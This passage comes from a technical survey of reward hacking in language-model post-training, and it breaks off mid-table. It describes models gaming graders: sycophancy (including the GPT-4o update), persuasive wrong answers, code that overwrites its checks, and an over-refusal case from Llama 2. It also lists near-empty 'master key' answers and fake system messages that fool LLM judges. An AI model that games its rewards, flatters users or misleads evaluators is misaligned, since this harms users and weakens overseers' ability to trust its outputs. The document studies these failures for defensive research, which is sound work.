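A success reward still allows drift in whatever it does not score. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that when only the final answer counts, a model's written reasoning can move arbitrarily far from human language without lowering reward. In their experiments, this happened on new kinds of task that the starting model could not already solve. They also prove that any limit on the drift restricts the achievable reward. However, they measure divergence in the opposite direction from the KL penalty, averaging over human text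 instead of the policy's outputs. Under the usual penalty, a policy that always gives the correct answer has a finite divergence, so a high enough limit would not restrict its reward.

### What this means for testing reach

A policy trained with the penalty may fail to learn an exploit that the reference policy almost never produces, either because it never sampled the exploit or because the extra reward didn't outweigh the penalty. Only the first reason would show that the search was unable to find such outputs.

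To tell whether an exploit is absent because of the penalty or because the search failed to find it, researchers can measure how likely the exploit is under the reference policy. Suppose it is 50 nats less likely than ordinary answers and scores 8 units higher. At β = 0.1 the penalty for it is 5 units, so the best penalized policy would produce it almost every time. If the trained policy never produces it, the penalty cannot be the reason. If the exploit scores only 3 units higher, the best policy would hardly ever produce it, so its absence doesn't show whether the search could have found it. Researchers would then need to repeat the run with a smaller β or no penalty.

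They also need to count the exploit directly, because the overall KL divergence can be low even when the exploit is present. A policy that produces this 50-nat exploit in 1 percent of its answers, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, has a KL divergence of only about 0.44 nats from that model.

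## Exploits that training has found in reward models

Researchers and companies have documented many exploits that reinforcement learning found in reward models. Some models overvalued a feature that usually goes with quality, and some reproduced the mistakes of human raters. Others gave high scores to text that no person would accept.

### Longer answers

Raters often prefer longer answers, sometimes with good reason, because a longer answer can contain more information. Lambert says in *Lecture 9* that users find long, complete answers more thorough, helpful and trustworthy. A reward model that learns this preference will give longer answers higher scores whether or not the extra text is useful.

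Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain in reward came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains general questions with human judgments, Stack contains technical questions with votes from website users, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse replies. The researchers grouped answers by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group, where differences in length could explain almost none of the gain.

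They also trained policies on a reward that ignored content and was highest at a fixed target length. Language models acting as judges compared the results with the starting model:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain unrelated to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
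| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2 percent figure is fragile because training made WebGPT answers so much longer that few from before and after training fell into the same length group. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, and the figure was then 15 percent.

The judges may also have favored length, but length alone does not explain their choices. On WebGPT, the policy trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent of the time. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48 percent of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to write more descriptive answers to make them longer. Some of the extra length was therefore probably a real improvement. Training on the learned reward produced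 answers almost twice as long as the length-only policy's, but they won only two percentage points more often.

Human raters preferred longer answers only mildly, choosing them in 56 percent of the comparisons in the WebGPT data. Yet among answers to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The model learned little from most comparisons, and the longer answer had won most of those it predicted confidently. In most of its confident mistakes, it also favored the longer answer.

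Training easily found this flaw because every batch contains some answers that are longer than others. The direct harm was wasted reading time. Fixing the flaw was harder. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones, the new policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the ordinary PPO policy 57 percent of the time. On WebGPT, balancing the data left the reward model barely more accurate than chance, and on RLCD the reward model's scores still correlated with length.

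Length also distorted comparisons between models. Lambert recounts that two popular automatic benchmarks, AlpacaEval and WildBench, added corrections for length after some models got implausibly high scores. In April 2025, Meta reached second place on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on competing answers, with a version of Llama 4 tuned for those voters. Its answers were long, enthusiastic and full of emoji. The released version later ranked far lower, and the site changed its policies.

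### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of using metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures to a reward for playfulness. OpenAI rewarded playful answers when training "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could choose, and that reward turned out to favor these metaphors. OpenAI does not say how it computed the reward, but scoring playfulness almost certainly requires a learned grader.

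After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 percent more often and "gremlin" 52 percent more often. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. When GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with that personality as without it.

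OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward stood out because it tended to score the outputs that mentioned the creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it. OpenAI describes a loop that can spread such a habit further. Training makes the rewarded word more common in the model's outputs, developers reuse some of those outputs for supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model produces the word even more often. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and unusually many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

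OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never offered that personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes a stopgap instruction that OpenAI added to Codex, telling it never to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

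No benchmark or training metric had revealed the problem. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed it mention goblins a few times asked colleagues to count the mentions. The habit did little harm beyond annoying some people, but it shows that correcting a reward may come too late, because the next model's training data may already include the policy's outputs.

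### Flattery

The reward model exaggerated a mild preference for longer answers. A reward model can also learn a mistaken preference, such as a rater's liking for answers that agree with the user. Researchers call the resulting behavior sycophancy.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98 percent of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy dropped by as much as 27 percent. These models are long out of date, but the study is still useful because it traced the behavior to human judgments.

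The researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons for 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive each answer was. They then estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of those choices, although no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

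The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 266 common misconceptions, comparing its scores for an answer that persuasively agreed with the user and for answers that corrected the mistake. It scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time. The test was demanding, because each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts under the reward model behind an earlier Claude.

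Training exploited this weakness only partly. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the policy became more likely to praise text that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But best-of-n sampling with the same reward model, for n up to 32, made answers less likely to repeat that mistake or to agree with a wrong suggestion. The model was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning.

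Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured whether models drop an answer because the user objects. They tested 13 versions of models from five families, covering each available stage of training. Models fresh from pretraining rarely dropped their answers, but every version with further training did. That further training starts with imitation of example answers, so the comparison does not show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

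### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Lambert cites a user who reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet", which the model called "incredibly powerful".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the increase in sycophancy partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other changes, including fresher data and better use of the model's memory of past conversations, may also have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

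A small change in the weights of combined rewards can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer one point below a frank one, while the user-feedback reward scores it two points above. If user feedback is added with a weight of 0.4, the frank answer's total is 0.2 points higher. With a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer's total is 0.2 points higher. Lambert's intuition is that reinforcement learning always optimizes whichever objective is easiest to move, and flattery is easy for a language model to produce.

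OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, they were told to focus on tone and style, and their instructions did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. An experiment that used user approval as the gold reward would have recorded the update as an improvement.

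The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI did not estimate how many of them the update harmed, but it acknowledged risks to mental health and noted that many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems of this kind.

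### Persuasive wrong answers

People can recognize flattery if they look for it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can make mistakes harder to recognize. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the other, another model of the same size wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

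The researchers trained one policy for the reading task against a reward model that imitated human judgments of such arguments, and another against a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated their evaluators, who mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests. The programming result therefore concerns a flawed automatic check rather than a learned reward model.

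People then judged outputs from before and after PPO without knowing which model had written them. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. In every setting they approved of more outputs after training, though the outputs were hardly more often correct:

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
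| Reading, specialized reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the specialized reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance at choosing between the two options. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes for both reading models and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy.

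The starting model for the reading task already invented evidence, but some of it was irrelevant, and the model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other within the same argument. The trained policy argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming policy wrote code that was harder to follow but passed the evaluators' own tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set for that problem, while the starting model's program passed 58.3 percent of the full set.

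Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and wrong outputs misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed rewards, rather than PPO itself, made wrong outputs more convincing.

The time limits probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and most people would need around 15 minutes to read one, so in three minutes the evaluators had to rely heavily on the argument. But developers often collect ratings under similar time pressure, and Wen and colleagues point out that many ratings come from anonymous users who spend about a minute on each.

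The researchers could detect the problem only because both tasks have known answers. A developer who read a sample of outputs could be misled just as the evaluators were. A probe of the model's internal activations also did little better than chance on the programming policy, although it had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it.

### A learned reward in DeepSeek-R1

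*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a reasoning model mostly with rules that check whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for these tasks because it had seen reward hacking when using them in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power.

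DeepSeek had no rule for scoring answers to general requests, so it trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also kept the lengths of winning and losing answers comparable across the dataset, to guard against the length bias that Singhal and colleagues had measured.

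These measures did not solve the problem. DeepSeek shows a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy got worse at competitive programming problems from the site Codeforces. In the final version, the last stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400, which was in effect early stopping.

DeepSeek calls this reward hacking but does not describe any kind of output that the reward model overrated. The comparisons behind the reward contained no reasoning questions, so the policy may have lost some of its programming skill because nothing in that reward favored keeping it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts this kind of loss for qualities that a reward omits. A benchmark can reveal such a decline, but developers would need to read the outputs to tell whether the policy exploited the reward model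 or just lost a skill that the reward omitted.

Lambert raises a similar doubt about an older complaint. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, and many people blamed RLHF. Lambert thinks such refusals mainly reflected developers' excessive caution at the time. If the developers had asked for caution, a policy that refused too much was doing what they asked.

### Answers with nothing in them

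When Stiennon and colleagues optimized heavily, the summaries were ugly but still conveyed the gist of the post. Lambert mentions an early over-optimized model that only repeated the word "Javascript", though a more recent collapse is better documented.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on a broad collection of questions. The judge, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, received each question, the policy's answer and a correct reference answer, and replied yes or no depending on whether the two answers matched. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence rose sharply. On 5,000 questions held back from training, 94 percent of its answers were just the words "Thought Process:" and another 3 percent were "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge rated about 90 percent of the policy's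 answers correct.

Language models often begin a worked solution with a phrase like this one, so the policy only had to learn to stop there. Training probably sampled a few answers that ended early, and each time the judge accepted one, the update made stopping early more likely. On five benchmarks, the same judge accepted "Thought process:" alone between 67 and 91 percent of the time. Whenever real attempts succeeded less often than that, that answer had the higher expected reward.

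The run's KL penalty (β = 0.01) was too weak to prevent this. If we ignore the run's reward rescaling, an acceptance rate 30 percentage points higher is worth 30 nats under the formula in the previous section. That difference would make an empty answer worth producing even if the starting model were ten trillion times less likely to give it than an ordinary answer.

Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges on ten near-empty answers they call "master keys", such as a blank space, a colon, and the word "Solution" and its translations. For some of these judges, the table shows the average acceptance rate across all ten keys and five benchmarks, and the highest rate for any one key on any one benchmark. Kappa measures agreement with human verdicts on ordinary answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

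| Judge | Kappa | Average false positives | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained as a judge | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, repaired judge | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The judge's verdicts in the failed run matched human verdicts almost as well as GPT-4o's did. The judge would have passed an ordinary accuracy test, because a sample of normal answers contains hardly any empty ones.

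Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models make this mistake, even when given the correct answer, because they solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's. When the researchers removed the question from the judge's prompt, the 72-billion-parameter judge's false positive rate fell from 88 percent to zero on a set of school mathematics problems, but only from 62 to 50 percent on open-ended reasoning questions. Asking judges to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts helped some judges and made others much worse.

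To repair the judge, the researchers had a language model write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labeled it wrong. A typical example states only that solving the problem requires finding the mode and the median. They added these to 160,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. None of the ten master keys was in the training data, so the repaired judge had learned something more general than a list of forbidden phrases.

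However, much of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, since the same model trained on those alone accepted only 1.1 percent of the master keys on average. Adding the truncated solutions mainly fixed the remaining weak spots, such as an 11.5 percent false positive rate for a blank space on the open-ended questions. A low false positive rate on ten fixed phrases does not rule out that the model would accept other empty answers a policy might learn to produce.

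This collapse ruined a training run but harmed nobody, and anyone who read a few outputs would have seen what went wrong.

### An attacker's find or an amplified bias

The empty answers look most like the work of an attacker, because one short phrase with no content fooled the judge on almost any question. But a worst-case search would have had no particular reason to choose "Thought Process:". In the later tests, the same judge accepted "Solution" 82 percent of the time on average across the five benchmarks, and "Thought process:" 79 percent. It also accepted a lone colon 69 percent of the time. Yet "Solution" made up less than 1 percent of the trained policy's answers, if it appeared at all, and the researchers, not the training run, discovered that a colon works. This is weak evidence that training settled on a phrase the policy was already inclined to write, since the difference between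 the two phrases is small and the training questions differed from those in the later tests.

The persuasive answers resemble an attack in their effect, since they fooled people who were trying hard to find mistakes and whose verdicts were not used in training. But they seem to have a more ordinary origin, because the starting model already made up evidence and training favored the versions that sounded better. Code that handles simple inputs but fails on hard ones will pass simple tests, no matter who writes the tests. Wen and colleagues did not need to assume that the policy represented its evaluators in any way, though their results do not rule this out.

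Length, goblins and flattery are clearer cases of amplified bias. The starting models already varied in how long and how agreeable their answers were, and "goblin" is an ordinary word that a playful writer might use. In each case, training could gradually increase outputs that were already fairly common. Best-of-n sampling reduced some kinds of flattery, although flattery could fool the reward model it used. A search for that model's worst errors is unlikely to have done this.

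So none of these cases shows that training can find exploits beyond what the policy was already inclined to produce. But the cases are not a fair sample, because people noticed most of them when the behavior was frequent or odd, and Wen and colleagues found theirs because they had an answer key. An exploit that is rare, or that also fools the people checking for it, is much less likely to appear in a list like this.

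An exploit's strangeness is also a poor guide to the harm it does. The policy that answered every question with "Thought Process:" never reached a user. The flattering model passed its tests, pleased the people who tried it, and was then released to ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

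## Which flaws training finds and which it misses

To test which flaws training misses, researchers can attack a grader deliberately, record the flaws they expose, and check which of them a policy learns to exploit when trained against the same grader. This is a better test than a list of known exploits, which can't show what training missed. In such experiments, training misses many flaws that an attacker finds easily. Whether training finds a flaw depends largely on how often the policy already produces answers that trigger it.

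### Two ways to reach a flaw

Training scores only what the policy writes. The policy can therefore reach a flaw only if it already writes answers that trigger it occasionally, or if it can get to such answers through a series of changes that each raise the score.

Training is more likely to find an exploit when each part of it raises the score on its own. Suppose an exploit needs three unusual features in the same answer, and the policy initially produces each one independently in one answer out of a thousand. If only the full combination scores well, the policy will write it about once in a billion answers, and a training run will probably miss it. If each feature also raises the score a little by itself, training makes all three common, and the combination soon appears.

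Kwa and colleagues built such a path on purpose. They added a heavy-tailed error term, based on how often the word "the" appeared, to a reward model and trained a small language model against it with PPO. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later its answers contained a huge number of them, and the proxy reward passed one billion. The starting model would almost never have written such text. They also adjusted the KL penalty during training to aim for a fixed divergence, but this did not prevent the failure.

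*Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, describes what may be a natural example. During reinforcement learning on search tasks, an agent learned to fill its tool calls with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. The strings overwhelmed the language model that judged part of the result, causing it to accept failed attempts. The growing complexity suggests that the agent reached the exploit gradually, but only the scores along the way could confirm this. Adding a style check to the judge stopped the exploit.

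### Flaws that training left alone

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared what fools a judge with what training exploits. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on mathematics problems. A program checked each answer first, and a small language model judged only the answers that the program rejected, because such programs often reject correct answers in an unexpected format. One run used an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge, and another used the same model after fine-tuning for the task had made it more accurate on a fixed test set.

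Training exploited only the fine-tuned reviewer. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy's answers fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or with long stretches of nonsense.

The researchers then tested both reviewers on 13 kinds of worthless answers. The off-the-shelf reviewer accepted 24 percent of answers made only of symbols and 21 percent of the nonsense answers. The fine-tuned reviewer accepted 30 percent and 11 percent, respectively. An attacker could easily have fooled either reviewer, so these flaws alone don't explain why training exploited only the fine-tuned one. Huang and colleagues guess that their policy was too weak to exploit the off-the-shelf reviewer.

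### A forecast from two measurements

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a more precise explanation and tested it by making forecasts before training. They measured the policy's propensity for each kind of worthless answer and the judge's false positive rate for it, meaning the share of problems on which the judge accepts that answer as correct. The product gives a quantity they call exposure:

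rewarded exploits per training step = N × propensity × false positive rate,

where N is the number of answers the policy writes per step. In their runs N was 256. If the policy gives a certain worthless answer 4 percent of the time and the judge accepts it 10 percent of the time, the expected number is 256 × 0.04 × 0.10, or about one per step. Over a run of 300 steps, that adds up to about 300 rewarded exploits even if the answer never becomes more common. In a preliminary run, a policy began to exploit a deliberately broken judge after about that many.

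Lyu and colleagues tested seven judges on 14 families of empty or manipulative answers, 13 of them from Huang and colleagues. The families include lone punctuation marks, random characters, single words of approval, unsupported claims that the answer is correct, text disguised as instructions to the grader, and the near-empty openers that caused the collapse described in the previous section. Each judge saw one typical answer from each family on 471 problems. The judges differed greatly. One accepted each answer on at most 0.4 percent of problems, while another accepted a lone symbol on 85 percent of problems but almost never accepted any of the others.

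Only 19 of the 174,760 responses from the policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, belonged to any of the families. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 such responses per step. In three control runs against the most vulnerable judge, the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps.

### Raising the propensity on purpose

Lyu and colleagues tested whether propensity causes exploitation by changing the policy's propensities before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with worthless ones. Each family of worthless answers made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three starting policies, so that every family appeared at every percentage while the judges stayed the same. They then measured the propensities, recorded their forecasts and trained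 with GRPO for 300 steps, with no KL penalty and the judge as the only reward. They counted a family as exploited once wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive checks.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 33 main runs with seeded policies. In all 12, the family that the policy exploited first had the highest exposure. That family had the highest false positive rate in only six runs and the highest propensity in only two. A worst-case search would have picked the answer that the judge accepts most often, and so a different family in the other six runs.

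The false positive rate is still a good guide to which flaws are likely to be exploited. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, a randomly chosen exploited family had higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97 percent of the time. The figure was 94 percent for the false positive rate alone, 85 percent for propensity alone, and 38 percent for the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers, which is worse than the 50 percent expected by chance.

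The effect of the dose is less certain. In those 24 runs, the policy exploited a family in 7 of 112 cases at the highest dose, 2 of 112 at the middle dose and none at the lowest. The formal test narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). Six further runs give better evidence. In each, the researchers seeded only two families, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples, and chose them so that exposure favored one family while propensity or the false positive rate favored the other. The table shows one run from each of the three settings:

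| Seeded answer | Propensity | False positive rate | Exposure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | exploited first, step 60 |
| Claim of a proof | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | not exploited |
| | | | | |
| Lone symbol | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | exploited first, step 40 |
| Near-empty opener | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | exploited later, step 50 |
| | | | | |
| Claim of a proof | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | exploited first, step 60 |
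| Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | not exploited |

In all six runs, the policy first exploited the family with the higher exposure.

Exposure also predicts when exploitation begins. In the main runs, the policy collected between 234 and 804 rewarded answers from a family before exploitation began, so if it collects them twice as fast, exploitation should begin in about half the time. The fitted formula predicts onset near step 138 for an exposure of 2 and near step 68 for an exposure of 4. In the six runs with two seeded families, exploitation always began within the forecast window, but the windows were wide (steps 44 to 153 in one case), and exploitation consistently began before the central forecast.

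These results may also explain why training exploited only one of Huang and colleagues' reviewers. Lyu and colleagues used the same two models as judges. The fine-tuned judge accepted one lone symbol as an answer on 63 percent of problems, and the off-the-shelf judge accepted it on 13 percent. Averages over a family of similar answers had hidden this gap. Policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the off-the-shelf judge only in the one run where a family's exposure was high enough, and this did not require a stronger policy.

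### When an exploit beats an ordinary answer

Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with one family blocked by a rule, as a developer might patch a known flaw. The forecast was right about the first exploited family in three of them. Where they had blocked the family exploited in the original run, another took its place, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later.

The forecast failed in the fourth run because it doesn't account for how often the judge accepts ordinary answers. The judge accepted the predicted exploit 30 percent of the time, but it also accepted 26 percent of the starting policy's answers. Switching to the exploit therefore offered a gain of only four percentage points.

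The same competition makes exploits less attractive on easy problems. In a GRPO group of eight, if the judge accepts a share q of the answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

The value of q was about 0.2 on hard problems and 0.65 on easy ones, which gives advantages of 1.9 and 0.7. The advantage is smaller on easy problems because a policy that can earn reward by solving the problems gains less from exploiting the judge. None of the 12 runs on easy problems led to exploitation, even for families with exposures as high as 9.4.

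The evidence is strong for these runs but narrow, because it comes from one small policy, short training and answers that the researchers already knew to look for. The main runs started from only three seeded policies, and natural training data might not raise propensities in the same way. However, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, describes a similar result that Egashira and colleagues got with planted flaws. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", true accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. The damage tracked how often the trigger appeared at the start, multiplied by its advantage over other answers, and training did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time.

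### Shortcuts that come with good answers

An exploit that earns little reward itself can also become common if it tends to appear in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a language-model judge, so that it gave a fixed bonus to any answer with a certain feature: specific words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy against this judge with GRPO and tested each bias on two datasets, one of medical questions and one of general instructions.

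The policy exploited six of the eight planted biases. The odds ratio in the table compares how often the feature occurred in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means no association, and a value below 1 means the feature was less common in successful answers.

| Planted bias | Dataset | Odds ratio | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
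| Specific words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Specific words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The policy generally first exploited the features that good answers also contained. Wang and colleagues think that training reinforced these features along with the good answers. But there were only six cases, and the odds ratio doesn't measure how common a feature was, so differences in how readily the policy produced each feature might explain part of the pattern. The policy never exploited blessings in the instruction data or the format in the medical data, probably because it rarely produced them there.

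Training can also find a bias but be slow to exploit it fully. When asked directly to use the rewarded format, the policy succeeded only 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features. After training discovered the format bias, the exploit spread much more slowly than the others, and changing the size of the bonus hardly affected its speed.

### The same policy under different training settings

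How often a policy exploits a flaw at the start of training does not alone determine how soon exploitation becomes common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs in which Qwen models learned to write code under a flawed automatic check. Some policies that exploited the check more often at the start took longer to reach the point where half of their answers exploited it. The flaw was in a program rather than a learned reward, but the policy still had to sample an exploit before training could reinforce it.

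The training settings strongly affected how soon exploitation began. Drawing more answers per problem made it start earlier, as the exposure formula predicts. Starting with easy problems did too, perhaps because it left the hard ones, where honest solutions are rare, until the end. Deng and colleagues used a simple simulation to choose better orderings of the same problems that nearly doubled the time before exploits dominated.

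Behavior that was rare at first sometimes became dominant. In one setting, the policy often wrote faulty programs that happened to pass the visible tests and much less often wrote programs that just listed the expected outputs, but the second kind eventually became the main one. Deng and colleagues also found that reinforcing an exploit on one problem can make it more likely on others, so the number of rewards it earns on the same problem does not capture its whole effect.

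Earlier training data can change how inclined a model is to cheat when reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tests models in a setting where they can overwrite the code that checks their answers, and finds that most off-the-shelf models have no strong tendency to cheat there. Gupta and Joshi report that two of the study's eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without special preparation. They then fine-tuned six models on worked examples, only 1.2 percent of which contained cheating. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed.

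### Attacking a reward model with gradients

An attacker with access to a reward model's weights does not need a policy to propose answers. Gradients show roughly which changes to a text would raise its score most, so the attacker can change tokens directly, even if the text becomes unnatural. Kwa and colleagues ran this kind of attack on Starling 7B, an open reward model, for 1,000 rounds.

The best input it found scored 2.24, compared with a typical score of 0.33 for text written by Llama 2 7B-chat, the reference policy. Its log-probability under that policy was about −1,340, so the policy would write it about once in 10^582 attempts. The input was about 133 tokens long, so its log-probability averaged about −10 nats per token. Choosing tokens uniformly at random from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 would give −10.4 nats per token, so the reference policy gave each token, on average, only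 slightly more probability than random choice would.

The attack therefore found text that scores well but that a policy could hardly use. Consider a policy that gives this answer 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy:

KL = 0.01 × (1,340 + log 0.01) ≈ 13.4 nats

gain in average score = 0.01 × (2.24 − 0.33) ≈ 0.019.

(The paper reports a gain of 0.0257, which comes from adding the two scores instead of subtracting them.) Choosing the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers would produce the same KL divergence, according to the best-of-n formula. If the scores followed a normal distribution, that choice would score about five standard deviations above average. Under the KL penalty, β would have to be below about 0.0014 before the optimal policy produced the attack's answer as often as all ordinary answers combined.

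This result comes from only one reward model and one attack. Kwa and colleagues say a stronger search might find much higher scores. The result also concerns a single text, and many similar texts could together be much more likely.

A gradient attack can also miss flaws that training finds, because the attacker and the policy search different parts of the space of possible texts. Gupta and Joshi describe a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution rather than only its answer. It resisted gradient attacks, but a policy trained against it with GRPO learned to exploit its bias toward a certain style. Rewording the policy's solutions removed 43 percent of the gain in reward.

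### Training a policy to be the attacker

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) made a closer comparison by using reinforcement learning for the attack. The attacking policy started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model as an ordinary policy. It earned reward for answers that the target reward model scored above the starting model's average but a second reward model scored very low. Such disagreement suggests that the target has overrated a bad answer.

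For comparison, they trained an ordinary policy on the target reward model's score alone, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. An attack succeeded if the target scored the policy's answer above another answer, but a gold reward model or human judges ranked the other answer higher.

| Target reward model | Who judged | Ordinary policy | Attacking policy |
|---|---|---|---|
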